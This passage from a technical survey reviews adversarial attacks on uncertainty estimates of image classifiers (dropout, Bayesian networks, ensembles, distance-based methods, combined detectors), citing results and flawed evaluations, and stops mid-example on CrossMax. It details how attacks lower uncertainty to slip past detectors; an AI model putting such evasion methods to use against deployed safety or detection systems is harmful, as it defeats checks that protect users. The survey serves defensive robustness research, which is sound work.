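Perhaps the detector used the wrong measure of uncertainty. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compared two candidates. Predictive entropy is the entropy H of the averaged prediction. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual passes:

I = H(average of the p_t) − average of H(p_t).

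Like variance, mutual information distinguishes two passes that both give (0.5, 0.5) from two that give (1, 0) and (0, 1). Predictive entropy is 0.69 in both cases, but mutual information is zero in the first and 0.69 in the second. Mutual information is therefore low for images that are merely ambiguous, such as a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, which would set off false alarms in a detector based on entropy. Smith and Gal also show that the variance used in the dropout detector is, up to a constant factor, the first term in a series expansion of the mutual information, which may explain why variance worked fairly well.

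The test used photographs of cats and dogs and a large pretrained network with dropout added near the output. Against an iterative attack with a budget of 5 brightness steps out of 255, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.73 and predictive entropy only 0.07. The second figure is far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so the network was almost always more confident about attacked images than about the others.

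Mutual information can't exceed the predictive entropy, because it is defined as the predictive entropy minus an expected entropy, which is never negative. If an attacker gets the averaged prediction to (0.99, 0.01), its entropy is 0.056, and the mutual information can be no higher. An attack that makes the averaged prediction confident enough therefore defeats both measures, even if it wasn't designed to target either.

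Smith and Gal concede that dropout alone is not a very convincing defence, and that attackers with full access can still succeed with changes too small to see. They also say that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, but in their own experiment the iterative attack changed the label more often with dropout on (90% of cases) than with it off (76%). They blame the remaining weakness on dropout being a crude approximation. When they mapped its uncertainty over a space of generated digits, they found "holes" where the network was confident about meaningless images. A small ensemble of dropout networks filled some of these holes.

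Even the modest success of mutual information did not last. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the published code and found three errors:

- The network's normalisation layers were still in training mode, in which they adjust to whatever batch of images they receive. The clean, noisy and attacked images went in as separate batches, so the outputs could reveal which group an image came from.
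- The code cut the noisy images' brightness values, which ran from 0 to 255, down to the range 0 to 1. This erased most of their content and made them all look alike, and the network became very certain about them. They then counted as easy successes for the detector.
- The attack applied the softmax function to outputs that were already probabilities. A second softmax turns (0.99, 0.01) into about (0.73, 0.27), which flattens the differences that the attack needs to follow.

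After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, rejecting the most uncertain images no longer improved accuracy on the rest, and mutual information had no advantage over entropy. A stronger attack first caused misclassifications with dropout switched off, then lowered the network's uncertainty with dropout switched on. It cut accuracy to 2% and evaded the detector.

### Wrong answers with high confidence and low uncertainty

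Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, attacked confidence and uncertainty together. They looked for the smallest change δ that raised the model's confidence in the wrong class above 0.95 while keeping its uncertainty no higher than for the original input.

This search is hard to run directly on a Bayesian neural network because the network's uncertainty changes abruptly from point to point. The researchers therefore attacked a Gaussian process classifier, which places a probability distribution over smooth functions and measures uncertainty by how much those functions differ at a given input. They used five two-class tasks: spam filtering and pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

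The attack always succeeded, although the confidence often ended at about 0.948, just short of the target. Keeping uncertainty low required almost no extra change to the input. On one MNIST task the average change per feature was 0.053 with or without this condition, and on the other it rose from 0.029 to 0.030.

Grosse and colleagues then gave the altered inputs to a Bayesian neural network that had not been used to create them. Normally that network was more confident and less uncertain when it was right. On the altered inputs this pattern reversed, with high confidence and low uncertainty on many wrong answers and low confidence on some right ones. Attacks transferred from an ordinary neural network did not cause this reversal. An attacker without access to a Bayesian network may therefore do better to create the attack on another Bayesian model. However, the evidence comes from small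 two-class problems, and the researchers report histograms without a success rate.

### The argument for inherent robustness

Dropout only approximates Bayesian inference, so its failures leave open whether the real thing would do better. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, a probability distribution over its weights. It updates the prior with the training data D to get the posterior,

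p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w),

and averages its predictions over weights w drawn from the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws these weights through a long simulation, and its samples approach the true posterior as the simulation runs on. It is the standard of quality for such networks but becomes impractical beyond a few hundred thousand weights. Variational inference is cheaper and fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

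Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, give a three-step theoretical argument for expecting robustness.

1. Suppose the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space of all inputs, and the network makes no errors anywhere on it. The loss is then zero all along the surface, so its gradient can only point away from the surface.
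2. The training data don't determine how the network behaves away from the surface. For any set of weights that fits the data and slopes one way off the surface, an infinitely wide network has another set that fits equally well and slopes the opposite way.
3. The posterior gives these opposite slopes equal weight, so they cancel in the average. An attacker who computes the gradient of the average prediction gets zero.

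The third step needs a proof, which relies on the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process. The average prediction of such a process is a weighted sum over the training points xᵢ,

m(x) = Σ aᵢ · g(x·x, x·xᵢ, xᵢ·xᵢ),

where the dots are dot products. In a two-dimensional example, let every training point lie on the horizontal axis, so that xᵢ = (sᵢ, 0), and let an attacker move the input x = (x₁, x₂) vertically. The product x·xᵢ equals x₁sᵢ and doesn't change. The product x·x equals x₁² + x₂², and its vertical slope is 2x₂, which is zero on the axis. The vertical gradient of m is therefore zero at every point on the axis.

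The example also shows a limit of the theorem. Off the axis, 2x₂ is no longer zero, so the gradient can be nonzero. PGD's random starting point will usually lie off the surface, and a zero gradient at the original image doesn't rule out harmful inputs nearby.

Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that their result also requires an infinitely wide network, an exact posterior and a flat data surface, although they expect it to hold approximately on curved surfaces. Only the average gradient vanishes, so each network drawn from the posterior may still be vulnerable. The guarantee covers only attacks that use gradients, and it applies to the average prediction, not to measured uncertainty.

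Their experiments seemed to support the theory. In a small regression problem with data on a line, the average gradient away from the line was 0.013 for an HMC network with 512 hidden units and 0.123 for an ordinary network of the same size. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1 per pixel, PGD failed on 86% of images for an HMC network, 51% for variational inference and 33% for an ordinary network. But the HMC network was less accurate on clean images, at 91.4% against 98.4%. A black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs was also less effective against the Bayesian networks.

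### The re-evaluation of Bayesian networks

Feng and colleagues checked the code behind these robustness claims, including the code for an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, and again found a second softmax. Many of the logits were also so large that the gradient was exactly zero, which accidentally produced gradient masking.

Third, the attack averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, when it should have used the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Suppose one sampled network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001. The second has a far larger loss, so an attack on the average loss concentrates on a network that is already wrong, although the attacker has to lower the first network's 0.9 to change the averaged label.

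The published accuracy under PGD on MNIST was 97.0% for HMC and 93.8% for variational inference. With the errors fixed and a budget of 0.3, it was 2.2% and 0.07%. The evaluation of Zhang and colleagues' 2021 method, which adds a term to the training objective to make Bayesian networks more robust, had similar problems. It attacked one randomly drawn network instead of the average, and it used a PGD step size in the thousands even though pixel values run from 0 to 1. At a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 3.6% in the original set-up and 0.04% after correction.

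Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with HMC, Monte Carlo dropout and two kinds of variational inference, one over the networks' weights and a more recent one over the functions they compute. The attacker had full access and used 40 steps of PGD, averaging over ten posterior samples at each step. The tests covered three tasks.

The first was ordinary classification. On Fashion-MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, PGD cut the HMC network's accuracy from 92.3% to 6.7%, while an ordinary network kept 8.0%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, a dropout network fell from 94.1% to 4.2% and an ordinary one from 93.5% to 4.7%. There was no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks at smaller budgets either. This matters because the 86% that Bortolussi and colleagues reported came from a smaller budget than the corrected MNIST figures, so the two are not directly comparable.

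In the second task, the networks had to detect attacks. Half the test images were clean and half attacked, and the system rejected the most uncertain images first. The score is accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the network gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and the worst detector, which rejects the clean images first, scores 12.5%. PGD+, an attack designed for this task, spends 40 steps making the label wrong and 40 more lowering the uncertainty.

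The third task was to recognise out-of-distribution inputs, which the researchers call semantic shift. They mixed digits with pictures of clothing, for which any digit label is wrong, and used PGD to lower the uncertainty on the clothing. This is an overconfidence attack, and the score works in the same way. The MNIST results, with a budget of 0.3, were these:

| Method | Accuracy under PGD | Attack detection under PGD+ | Out-of-distribution detection, no attack | Out-of-distribution detection under PGD |
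|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.6% | 60.2% | 83.9% | 47.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.5% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| Variational inference on weights | 0.6% | 20.3% | 83.9% | 18.0% |
| Variational inference on functions | 0.6% | 17.5% | 84.1% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary network | 1.1% | – | – | – |

Except with HMC, the uncertainty scores did much worse than random rejection, so a system that relied on them would mostly have rejected good inputs and kept bad ones. The attacker often didn't need to target uncertainty. Plain PGD, aimed only at the label, reduced attack detection with dropout to 24.6%, slightly below the figure for PGD+. The same effect appeared in 2017, when an attack that continued past the class boundary lowered U on nearly every CIFAR-10 image.

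On CIFAR-10, a weak one-step attack left out-of-distribution detection scores between 73% and 78%, close to the scores without an attack, while PGD reduced them to about 15%.

HMC is a partial exception. Its attack detection on MNIST remained above random, at 60.2%, although Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing. On Fashion-MNIST it scored 41.3%, which is below random but well above the 24% to 29% of the other methods. These results give some support to Smith and Gal's suggestion that better approximations to the posterior would yield better uncertainty. But HMC also lost nearly all its accuracy, so the results do not support the idea that better approximations protect the predicted label.

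The theorem still stands. Feng and colleagues don't dispute it, but say it doesn't seem to explain the robustness reported for real networks. Their HMC network had about 100,000 weights, and training larger ones took too much computation, so nobody has ruled out that much wider networks with accurate posteriors would come closer to the theoretical limit. For now, the theorem describes networks that nobody can build, and the finite networks tested so far offer no comparable protection.

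None of these detection tests included an underconfidence attack. In their third task, Feng and colleagues altered only the out-of-distribution images, and they note that an attacker could also alter the ordinary ones.

### Newer attacks and built-in defences

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) makes attacks on Bayesian uncertainty more general by letting the attacker choose a complete target distribution. The attacker then searches for the input change that brings the model's prediction closest to that target. For example, an attacker could make the margin of error on a predicted price much narrower or wider while leaving the price roughly unchanged. Unlike ACE, this attack doesn't require knowing the right answer.

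The difficulty is estimating the gradient, which contains a ratio of two averages over the posterior. Dividing one unbiased estimate by another gives a biased result. Arce and colleagues remove the bias by combining estimates from randomly chosen sample sizes. They report strong results when attacking predictive uncertainty, and their method applies to both regression and classification. The basic version assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the model, but they extend it to attackers with partial knowledge.

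Recent work tries to build robustness into Bayesian inference instead of assuming it. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) replaces the usual measure of fit with the fit under the worst allowed change to each input. The resulting posterior was consistently more robust in experiments, and the paper proves bounds on its expected error under attack. Most of the analysis is limited to linear regression, a much simpler model than a neural network.

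*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) works with neural networks and includes a model of the attacker in their training. Its tests include PGD+ and an attack that raises predictive entropy, so they cover attempts both to lower and to raise uncertainty. However, its only image dataset is MNIST, and Carlini and Wagner warned in 2017 that defences that work on MNIST often fail on CIFAR-10.

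## Deep ensembles and other estimators compared under attack

On clean data, a deep ensemble usually estimates uncertainty better than Monte Carlo dropout. Gillis and Trappenberg cite independent benchmarks in which ensembles beat approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration and detecting unfamiliar inputs, although the lead narrows once each member is properly calibrated. The ensembles' advantage is less clear under attack. A 2021 comparison found them more resistant than the alternatives, but one from 2023 ranked them last.

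### Why an ensemble might resist, and why it might not

To make an ensemble report low uncertainty, an attacker must get all its members to agree. Because the members start from different random weights, an input change that makes one network confident may not affect another. The dropout detector also relied on disagreement between predictions, and adaptive attacks defeated it, but its predictions all came from a single trained network.

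There are two reasons to doubt that deep ensembles withstand adaptive attacks. First, averaging the members' predictions doesn't hide the gradient. As with random defences, an attacker with full access can average the gradients of the individual predictions. Attacking five networks takes about five times as much computation as attacking one. Second, the members are trained on the same images and usually have the same architecture, so they tend to share weaknesses.

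By a rough calculation, independence among an ensemble's M members could multiply the L2 budget an attacker needs for a given effect by about √M. That is 2.2 times for five members and 3.2 times for ten. The calculation assumes small changes and member gradients that are equal in length and at right angles to one another, so their average is 1/√M times as long as each. If the gradients all point the same way, the ensemble gives no protection. Real ensembles presumably fall in between.

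### Three ways to make predictions agree

In their 2023 study, Ledda and colleagues aimed overconfidence attacks at Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of five networks and a distance-based method called DUQ. For dropout and ensembles, they compared three objectives:

- The minimum variance attack directly reduces the variance between the predictions.
- The auto-target attack picks the most likely wrong class c and minimises −log p̄_c, where p̄_c is the average probability of that class. It is based on the attack that Carlini and Wagner used against the dropout detector.
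- The stabilising attack minimises the same loss, but c is whichever class the model already favours, right or wrong.

The stabilising attack generally worked best. An invented example with two classes shows why. Three networks give the favoured class probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, with a variance of 0.0067. A minimum variance attack could move all three to 0.55. The variance would be zero, but the entropy of the average would be 0.69, almost the maximum, so a system that checks entropy would still reject the answer. A stabilising attack might move them to 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99. The variance would be 0.00002 and the entropy 0.07, so both measures would indicate a safe answer.

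Raising the average probability of a class towards 1 forces the networks to agree, because no network's probability can exceed 1. If the average is m, the variance across the networks is at most m(1 − m), which is 0.25 at m = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at m = 0.999.

On a correctly classified image, the auto-target attack must push the predictions across a class boundary, where they disagree most, before it can make them agree on the new class. This extra step uses part of the budget. With a large enough budget, the attack nearly matched the stabilising attack in most cases, but not, for example, when dropout had been added to an already trained network.

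Because of this detour, the result can depend on which altered image the tester saves, as discussed earlier. Suppose the variance along an auto-target attack goes from 0.010 to 0.030, then 0.080, then 0.004, and the label changes at the third value. A tester who saves the first misclassified image would conclude that the attack had raised uncertainty eightfold. Saving the least uncertain image instead would give 0.004, which counts as a success for the attacker.

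### Results on familiar images

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and three sizes of ResNet. Some dropout networks were trained with dropout, at rates of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and others had it added after training. The attacker had full access and ran 150 steps of PGD, with limits on the change to each pixel ranging from 1/255 to 8/255. For dropout networks, each attack step used 30 random passes, and the testers then measured the uncertainty over 100 passes.

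All three attacks reduced the uncertainty of every dropout network and ensemble. The minimum variance and stabilising attacks left accuracy unchanged, so monitoring accuracy would not have revealed them. The ensemble and the networks trained with dropout started with similar variance, but at 8/255 it fell to around 10⁻⁶ for the ensemble and around 10⁻⁴ for the networks trained with dropout. Ledda and colleagues were surprised that the ensemble was the least robust method.

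This is probably because the ensemble has only five fixed members, so the attacker can optimise the exact quantity that the system will measure. Dropout draws new random patterns for each prediction, so the attack has to work on patterns that were not used to optimise it, and some disagreement remains.

That remaining disagreement may have little practical value. A variance of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a spread of about one percentage point in the probabilities, and 10⁻⁶ to a tenth of a point. The dropout detector described earlier raised an alarm at 0.02, 200 times the larger variance. Thresholds differ between systems, but a detector with a threshold near that level would have accepted inputs with either variance.

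Ledda and colleagues also attacked a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. Dropout had been added to the network after training. The minimum variance attack left high uncertainty along the edges of objects, where the predicted class has to change abruptly. Pushing every pixel towards the most common class, usually the background, removed the edges and their uncertainty, but also erased the objects from the prediction. The evidence for this is two example images.

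### Unfamiliar images and distance-based methods

To test out-of-distribution inputs, the 2023 study mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. The networks had trained only on CIFAR-10, so every answer on a CIFAR-100 image was wrong and accuracy on the full mixture could not exceed 40%. A good uncertainty estimate would be highest for the 900 CIFAR-100 images, so they would be rejected first.

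Without an attack, all the methods were adequate at rejecting unfamiliar images before familiar ones. As the attacker's budget for the unfamiliar images grew, the methods began to reject familiar images first. At a budget of 8/255, the stabilising attack completely broke the ensembles and the networks with dropout added after training. Networks trained with dropout resisted it better, which is the main reason Ledda and colleagues rated dropout the most robust method.

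Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) needs only one pass through one network. It learns a centroid for each class in the network's feature space. An input gets the label of the nearest centroid, and its uncertainty depends on the distance d to that centroid. The usual similarity score is exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets the scale. An input at distance σ scores 0.61, and one at 3σ scores 0.01.

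To lower DUQ's uncertainty, an attacker only has to move the input's features towards the nearest centroid, with no randomness to average over. DUQ's design also helps an attacker who wants a wrong label, because moving the features close to another class's centroid both changes the label and lowers the uncertainty.

On the mixed images, small changes were enough to ruin DUQ's uncertainty estimates, but larger budgets didn't bring accuracy down to zero. Ledda and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images may be hard to move very close to a centroid. The attack's settings could also explain why accuracy stayed above zero. The ten steps of 0.001 used against DUQ can move a pixel by at most 0.01 from its starting point, or about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. Unless the attack started from a random point, it could not have used the rest of an 8/255 budget.

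An earlier experiment supports this second explanation. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, attacked ensembles, DUQ and two methods that combine a neural network with a Gaussian process, DUE and SNGP. Both constrain the network so that inputs far from the training data stay far from it in feature space. The attack used each method's gradients to raise the model's confidence in whichever class it already predicted, much as the later stabilising attack did.

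Zeng and colleagues trained one set of models on handwritten digits and tested it on letters (notMNIST), and trained another on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers (SVHN). The models rejected any answer with confidence below 0.9. Every answer was wrong, so a perfect system would have rejected 100% of them.

| Method | Letters, no attack | Letters, ε = 0.1 | Letters, ε = 0.3 | House numbers, no attack | House numbers, ε = 0.016 | House numbers, ε = 0.063 |
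|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 44% | 26% | 21% | 53% | 39–43% | 76% |
| DUQ | 98% | 78% | 40% | 100% | 72% | 4% |
| DUE | 69% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 81% | 82% |
| SNGP | 80% | 17% | 11% | 90% | 2% | 0% |

DUQ rejected all the house numbers before the attack but only 4% of them at the largest budget, so a strong enough attack can move unfamiliar images close to a centroid. SNGP's performance on house numbers collapsed at the smallest budget.

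The ensemble's figures provide little evidence about its robustness, because Zeng and colleagues attacked ensembles with a single step and the other methods with ten. On house numbers, the ensemble rejected more images at the largest attack budget than without any attack, which suggests that the attack was weak. DUE's steady 80% or so on house numbers is suspicious for the same reason, particularly since DUE failed completely on letters.

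Zeng and colleagues also tested ensembles whose members had trained on attacked images. The best of these rejected 98% of clean house numbers and still rejected 70% at the largest attack budget, but both the training and the test used single-step attacks.

### Whether more members help

Ledda and colleagues expected larger ensembles to be more robust, at a higher computing cost, but did not test any. Galil and El-Yaniv had already done so in 2021. Besides the ensembles of five and ten ResNet50s described earlier, they used ACE against an ensemble of three. The score is again the AURC multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better:

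| Number of networks | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9 | 269.0 | 555.4 |
| 3 | 65.3 | 176.9 | 533.4 |
| 5 | 63.8 | 154.8 | 523.3 |
| 10 | 63.0 | 133.7 | 510.5 |

At the smaller budget, going from one network to three helped most, and going from five to ten helped about as much as going from three to five. At the larger budget, which was ten times the smaller, even ten networks helped little. This fits the rough calculation above, in which ten fully independent members would make the attacker use only about 3.2 times the budget.

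These results led Galil and El-Yaniv to call ensembles more resilient than the other methods, the opposite of what Ledda and colleagues concluded. Galil and El-Yaniv's data support their claim for small budgets. At ε = 0.0005, the ensemble of five had an AURC 42% lower than a single ResNet50, whereas 30 dropout passes lowered MobileNetV2's AURC by only 9%. At ε = 0.005, the reduction was 6% for the ensemble and almost zero for dropout.

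Several differences between the two studies could explain their disagreement. ACE computes one gradient per image, while the 2023 attacks took 150 steps. The largest budget in the 2023 study was also about six times the larger one in the table. The studies also measured different things. The AURC depends on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, while the figures of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ are levels of variance. The results suggest that an ensemble makes an attack with a small budget and few steps harder, but doesn't stop one that takes many steps.

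### Attacks made on other models

An ensemble gives more protection when the attacker can't see it. In Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box tests at ε = 0.005, with ResNet50s as the attacker's substitute models, a single ResNet50 had an AURC of 436.9 and an ensemble of five had 279.1. The ensemble reduced AURC by 36%, compared with 6% when the attacker had full access at the same budget. The ensemble's AURC was lower still, at 182.1, when the substitutes had other architectures, so an attacker who guesses the architecture correctly has a considerable advantage.

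This suggests building an ensemble from different architectures. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested a small one that averaged the outputs of a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They built underconfidence attacks against the ViT alone, on CIFAR-100 images, with a budget of 0.05 per pixel. They used PGD and Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help.

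Both attacks transferred to the ResNet, whose average confidence on its own fell from 0.92 to 0.78 under Square Attack and to 0.73 under PGD. The ensemble's average confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.71 under Square Attack and to 0.64 under PGD. Neither attack used information about the ResNet or the averaging, so neither was adaptive against the ensemble. An attacker with access to both networks could average their gradients and would probably do more damage, but Obadinma and colleagues did not report such a test.

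The attacks were designed to keep the ViT's label, but the ensemble's labels evidently changed. After the PGD attack, the ensemble's accuracy must have been between 0.62 and 0.65, down from at least 0.90. This range follows from its mean confidence, which was 0.637, and its Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) error, a second measure of calibration in the study, which was 0.014. To compute the KS error, one sorts the predictions by confidence, keeps running totals of confidence and correct answers, and divides the largest gap between the totals by the number of predictions. The gap at the end of the list, divided the same way, is the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so this difference can't exceed the KS error.

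Under PGD, the ensemble's confidence and accuracy fell together, so its ECE rose only from 0.028 to 0.048. A tester who looked only at calibration would have missed the drop in both. Square Attack lowered confidence less but raised the ECE to 0.091.

### Ensembles trained to disagree

Designers can also train an ensemble's members to differ. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes the best-known method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which trains the networks together and rewards them for giving different predictions. This might make it harder to transfer attacks from a substitute model. ADP is the diversity ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues defeated with an adaptive attack.

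That test targeted labels and did not measure uncertainty, but there is reason to expect little protection for uncertainty either. According to *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020), the method encourages diversity among the classes that a network does not predict. One network might rank "dog" second to "cat" while another ranks "deer" second. A stabilising attack only requires the members to agree on "cat", which this diversity still allows. As the probability of "cat" approaches 1, the differences between the other classes' probabilities shrink towards zero.

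The same paper reviewed several other deliberately diverse ensembles and found that their designers had tested them with existing attacks and offered no certificates. A newer, more flexible attack by Arce and colleagues (2025) needs only samples from a model's predictive distribution, so an attacker could apply it to an ensemble by treating each member as a sample.

### Consistency under small changes

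Another way to get several predictions is to alter the input. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests a score based on six mild changes to an image: a two-degree rotation, small changes in brightness and contrast, slight noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. The score is

C = ½S + ½(1 − D),

where S is the share of changes that leave the label the same and D is the average change in confidence. If five of the six changes keep the label and confidence moves by 0.1 on average, C is about 0.87.

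On clean images, across 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset, the score separated right answers from wrong ones less well than ordinary softmax confidence (AUROC 0.82 against 0.88) and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. The study attributes the lower AUROC to the margin, the gap between the two largest logits. A mild change usually flips a label only when the margin is small, and softmax confidence already reflects a small margin.

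The consistency score did better against a fixed attack. PGD makes a network very confident in the wrong class, so attacked images usually got higher softmax confidence than clean ones. Softmax confidence had a detection AUROC of 0.37 at a budget of 2/255 and 0.02 at 8/255, while the consistency score had 0.83 and 0.73 at the same budgets.

The researchers then ran an adaptive attack on four of their 14 CIFAR-10 networks. It pushed the image away from its true label and also rewarded predictions that stayed the same under the six changes. A weight λ set the importance of this second goal:

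| Budget | λ | Attacks that changed the label | Detection AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

The researchers conclude that this attacker can fool the model or keep its predictions stable, but can rarely do both. That seems somewhat generous to the defence, since at λ = 1 and 8/255 the attack still changed 86% of labels and the detector was only moderately better than chance. At λ = 5 the attacked images looked much more stable than clean ones, which is more than evasion requires, so a weight between 1 and 5 might have given the attacker a better compromise. The researchers did not try stronger objectives and do not claim robustness.

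At λ = 5, the attack already succeeds for an attacker who cares only about confidence. More than 90% of the images kept their labels, and their consistency scores rose above those of clean images, so a doubtful answer could pass a fixed threshold. Among the attacked images, however, wrong answers still scored lower than right ones, with an AUROC of 0.86 at 4/255 and 0.82 at 8/255. This attack aimed to stabilise every image. An attack modelled on ACE would stabilise only the wrong answers and might reverse this ranking, but the study did not include one.

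## Combining several defences into one

Besides combining models of the same kind in deep ensembles, defenders have combined different kinds of defences, each too weak to rely on alone, hoping that one will detect an input that evades another. Results for the consistency score give this approach some support, because its adaptive attacker could usually change the label or keep the predictions stable, but seldom both. A combined defence needs conflicts like this, where evading one part makes another harder to evade.

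*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combinations and found little sign of such conflicts. A more complex combination from 2024 appeared to do far better until other researchers designed an attack against it.

### Three combinations of weak defences

Feature squeezing simplifies an image in two ways. Rounding the brightness to a few levels removes small changes to many pixels, and replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours removes large changes to a few. The classifier runs on the original and both simplified versions, and the system measures the distance between two outputs by adding up the differences in their class probabilities. If the original gives (0.95, 0.05) and the smoothed version gives (0.70, 0.30), the distance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The system flags an image when the largest distance exceeds a threshold, which was 0.3076 for MNIST.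 The designers reported a detection accuracy of 99.74% against two simple fixed attacks.

The specialist ensemble measures confidence as the share of voting networks that choose the winning class. For each class, the designers trained one specialist network on the classes that attacks most often confuse it with and another on all the remaining classes. They also trained one generalist network on every class, which makes 21 networks for ten digits. An attacked image should split the vote and therefore receive low confidence.

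He and colleagues assembled the remaining combination themselves from three detectors not designed to work together. Two are networks trained to recognise attacked images, one from the pixels and the other from the classifier's internal layers. The third is the density score of Feinman and colleagues. The system rejects an image if any of the three flags it.

### One objective for all the parts

An attacker can fold all the parts into a single loss and then run an ordinary attack. For the specialists, He and colleagues extended the Carlini–Wagner objective to a sum,

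‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σ ℓⱼ(x′),

where ℓⱼ is the loss of network j, and the sum covers every network that can vote for the attacker's chosen class. Driving the sum down pushes all of them towards the same wrong vote.

The attack combines the three detectors by taking a maximum. Let Dⱼ(x′) be positive when detector j raises an alarm, and let D be the largest of the three values. The attack reuses the extra "attacked" class from Carlini and Wagner's earlier work on these same detectors, with a logit of (D + 1) times the largest ordinary logit. Suppose the detectors give −0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, and the largest ordinary logit is 10. Then D is 0.3, the extra class gets 13, and the system rejects the image. If the attack lowers the second detector's value to −0.3, D becomes −0.2, the extra class gets 8, and the system accepts the image. The same construction combines the classifier and any number of detectors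 into one network with one additional class.

Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attack on feature squeezing followed the gradients of the original and smoothed versions of each image. It then kept only the images that also passed the complete detector, including the rounding step.

He and colleagues measured how far an attack had to change an image on average, in the L2 norm:

| Combination | Dataset | No defence | Strongest part alone | Whole combination |
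|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

The attacks on feature squeezing and the specialists succeeded on every image tested, in samples of about 100. The combinations made attackers change the images more, by roughly 60% for the three detectors and 80% for the specialists, which could stop some attacks under a strict enough limit on the size of the changes. But He and colleagues judged the changes still too small to matter to a person viewing the images.

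The CIFAR-10 figures for feature squeezing look odd because the full combination was easier to beat than its rounding step alone. An image that fools the full detector should nearly always fool the rounding step too, so the distortion needed to beat rounding alone can't be much above 0.601. The search against rounding alone was probably weaker, because it used the gradients of a network without the rounding step and relied on chance to find images that worked.

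The results are worse for confidence than for labels. The specialists voted unanimously on every attacked image, so the wrong answers had the highest confidence the system could assign. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had a lower average squeezing distance than the originals (0.168 compared with 0.225), which made them look more trustworthy.

To see why the three detectors added so little to one another, He and colleagues attacked each one separately and tried those attacks on the others. Attacks on the pixel detector fooled the internal-layer detector 43% of the time, and attacks on the internal-layer detector fooled the pixel detector 51% of the time. Both kinds fooled the density score more than 90% of the time, consistent with its earlier poor performance on CIFAR-10. Attacks on the density score fooled the other two only about 20% of the time. The detectors did therefore differ, but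 an attack on all three at once still needed only a small change to the image.

A single loss can work badly when its terms conflict, because the attacker has to find the right weight for each. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) avoids the weighting by attacking either the classifier or the detector at each step, after removing the component of that gradient that would disturb the other. The attack reduced four detection defences to 0% accuracy, with 0% of the attacks detected. Christian Gagné, one of the designers of the specialist ensemble, later acknowledged with Philippon in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) that most ensemble-based defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

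### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combines predictions at several levels of one system. The defence first turns each image into four copies at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. Each copy gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes of contrast and colour. The network classifies the stacked copies together.

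Fort and Lakshminarayanan then attach a simple classifier to each intermediate layer of the network. When they attacked only the final layer of an ordinary network, for instance to make it classify a dog as a car, most earlier layers still favoured the original class. Attacks on early, middle or late layers mostly affected layers in the same group. They therefore treat the layers as members of an ensemble, which they call a self-ensemble.

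To combine the predictions they use a method called CrossMax, which is meant to stop one badly fooled member from outvoting the rest. Suppose three networks give these logits for "cat" and "dog":

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Network 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Network 3, under attack | 0 | 50 |

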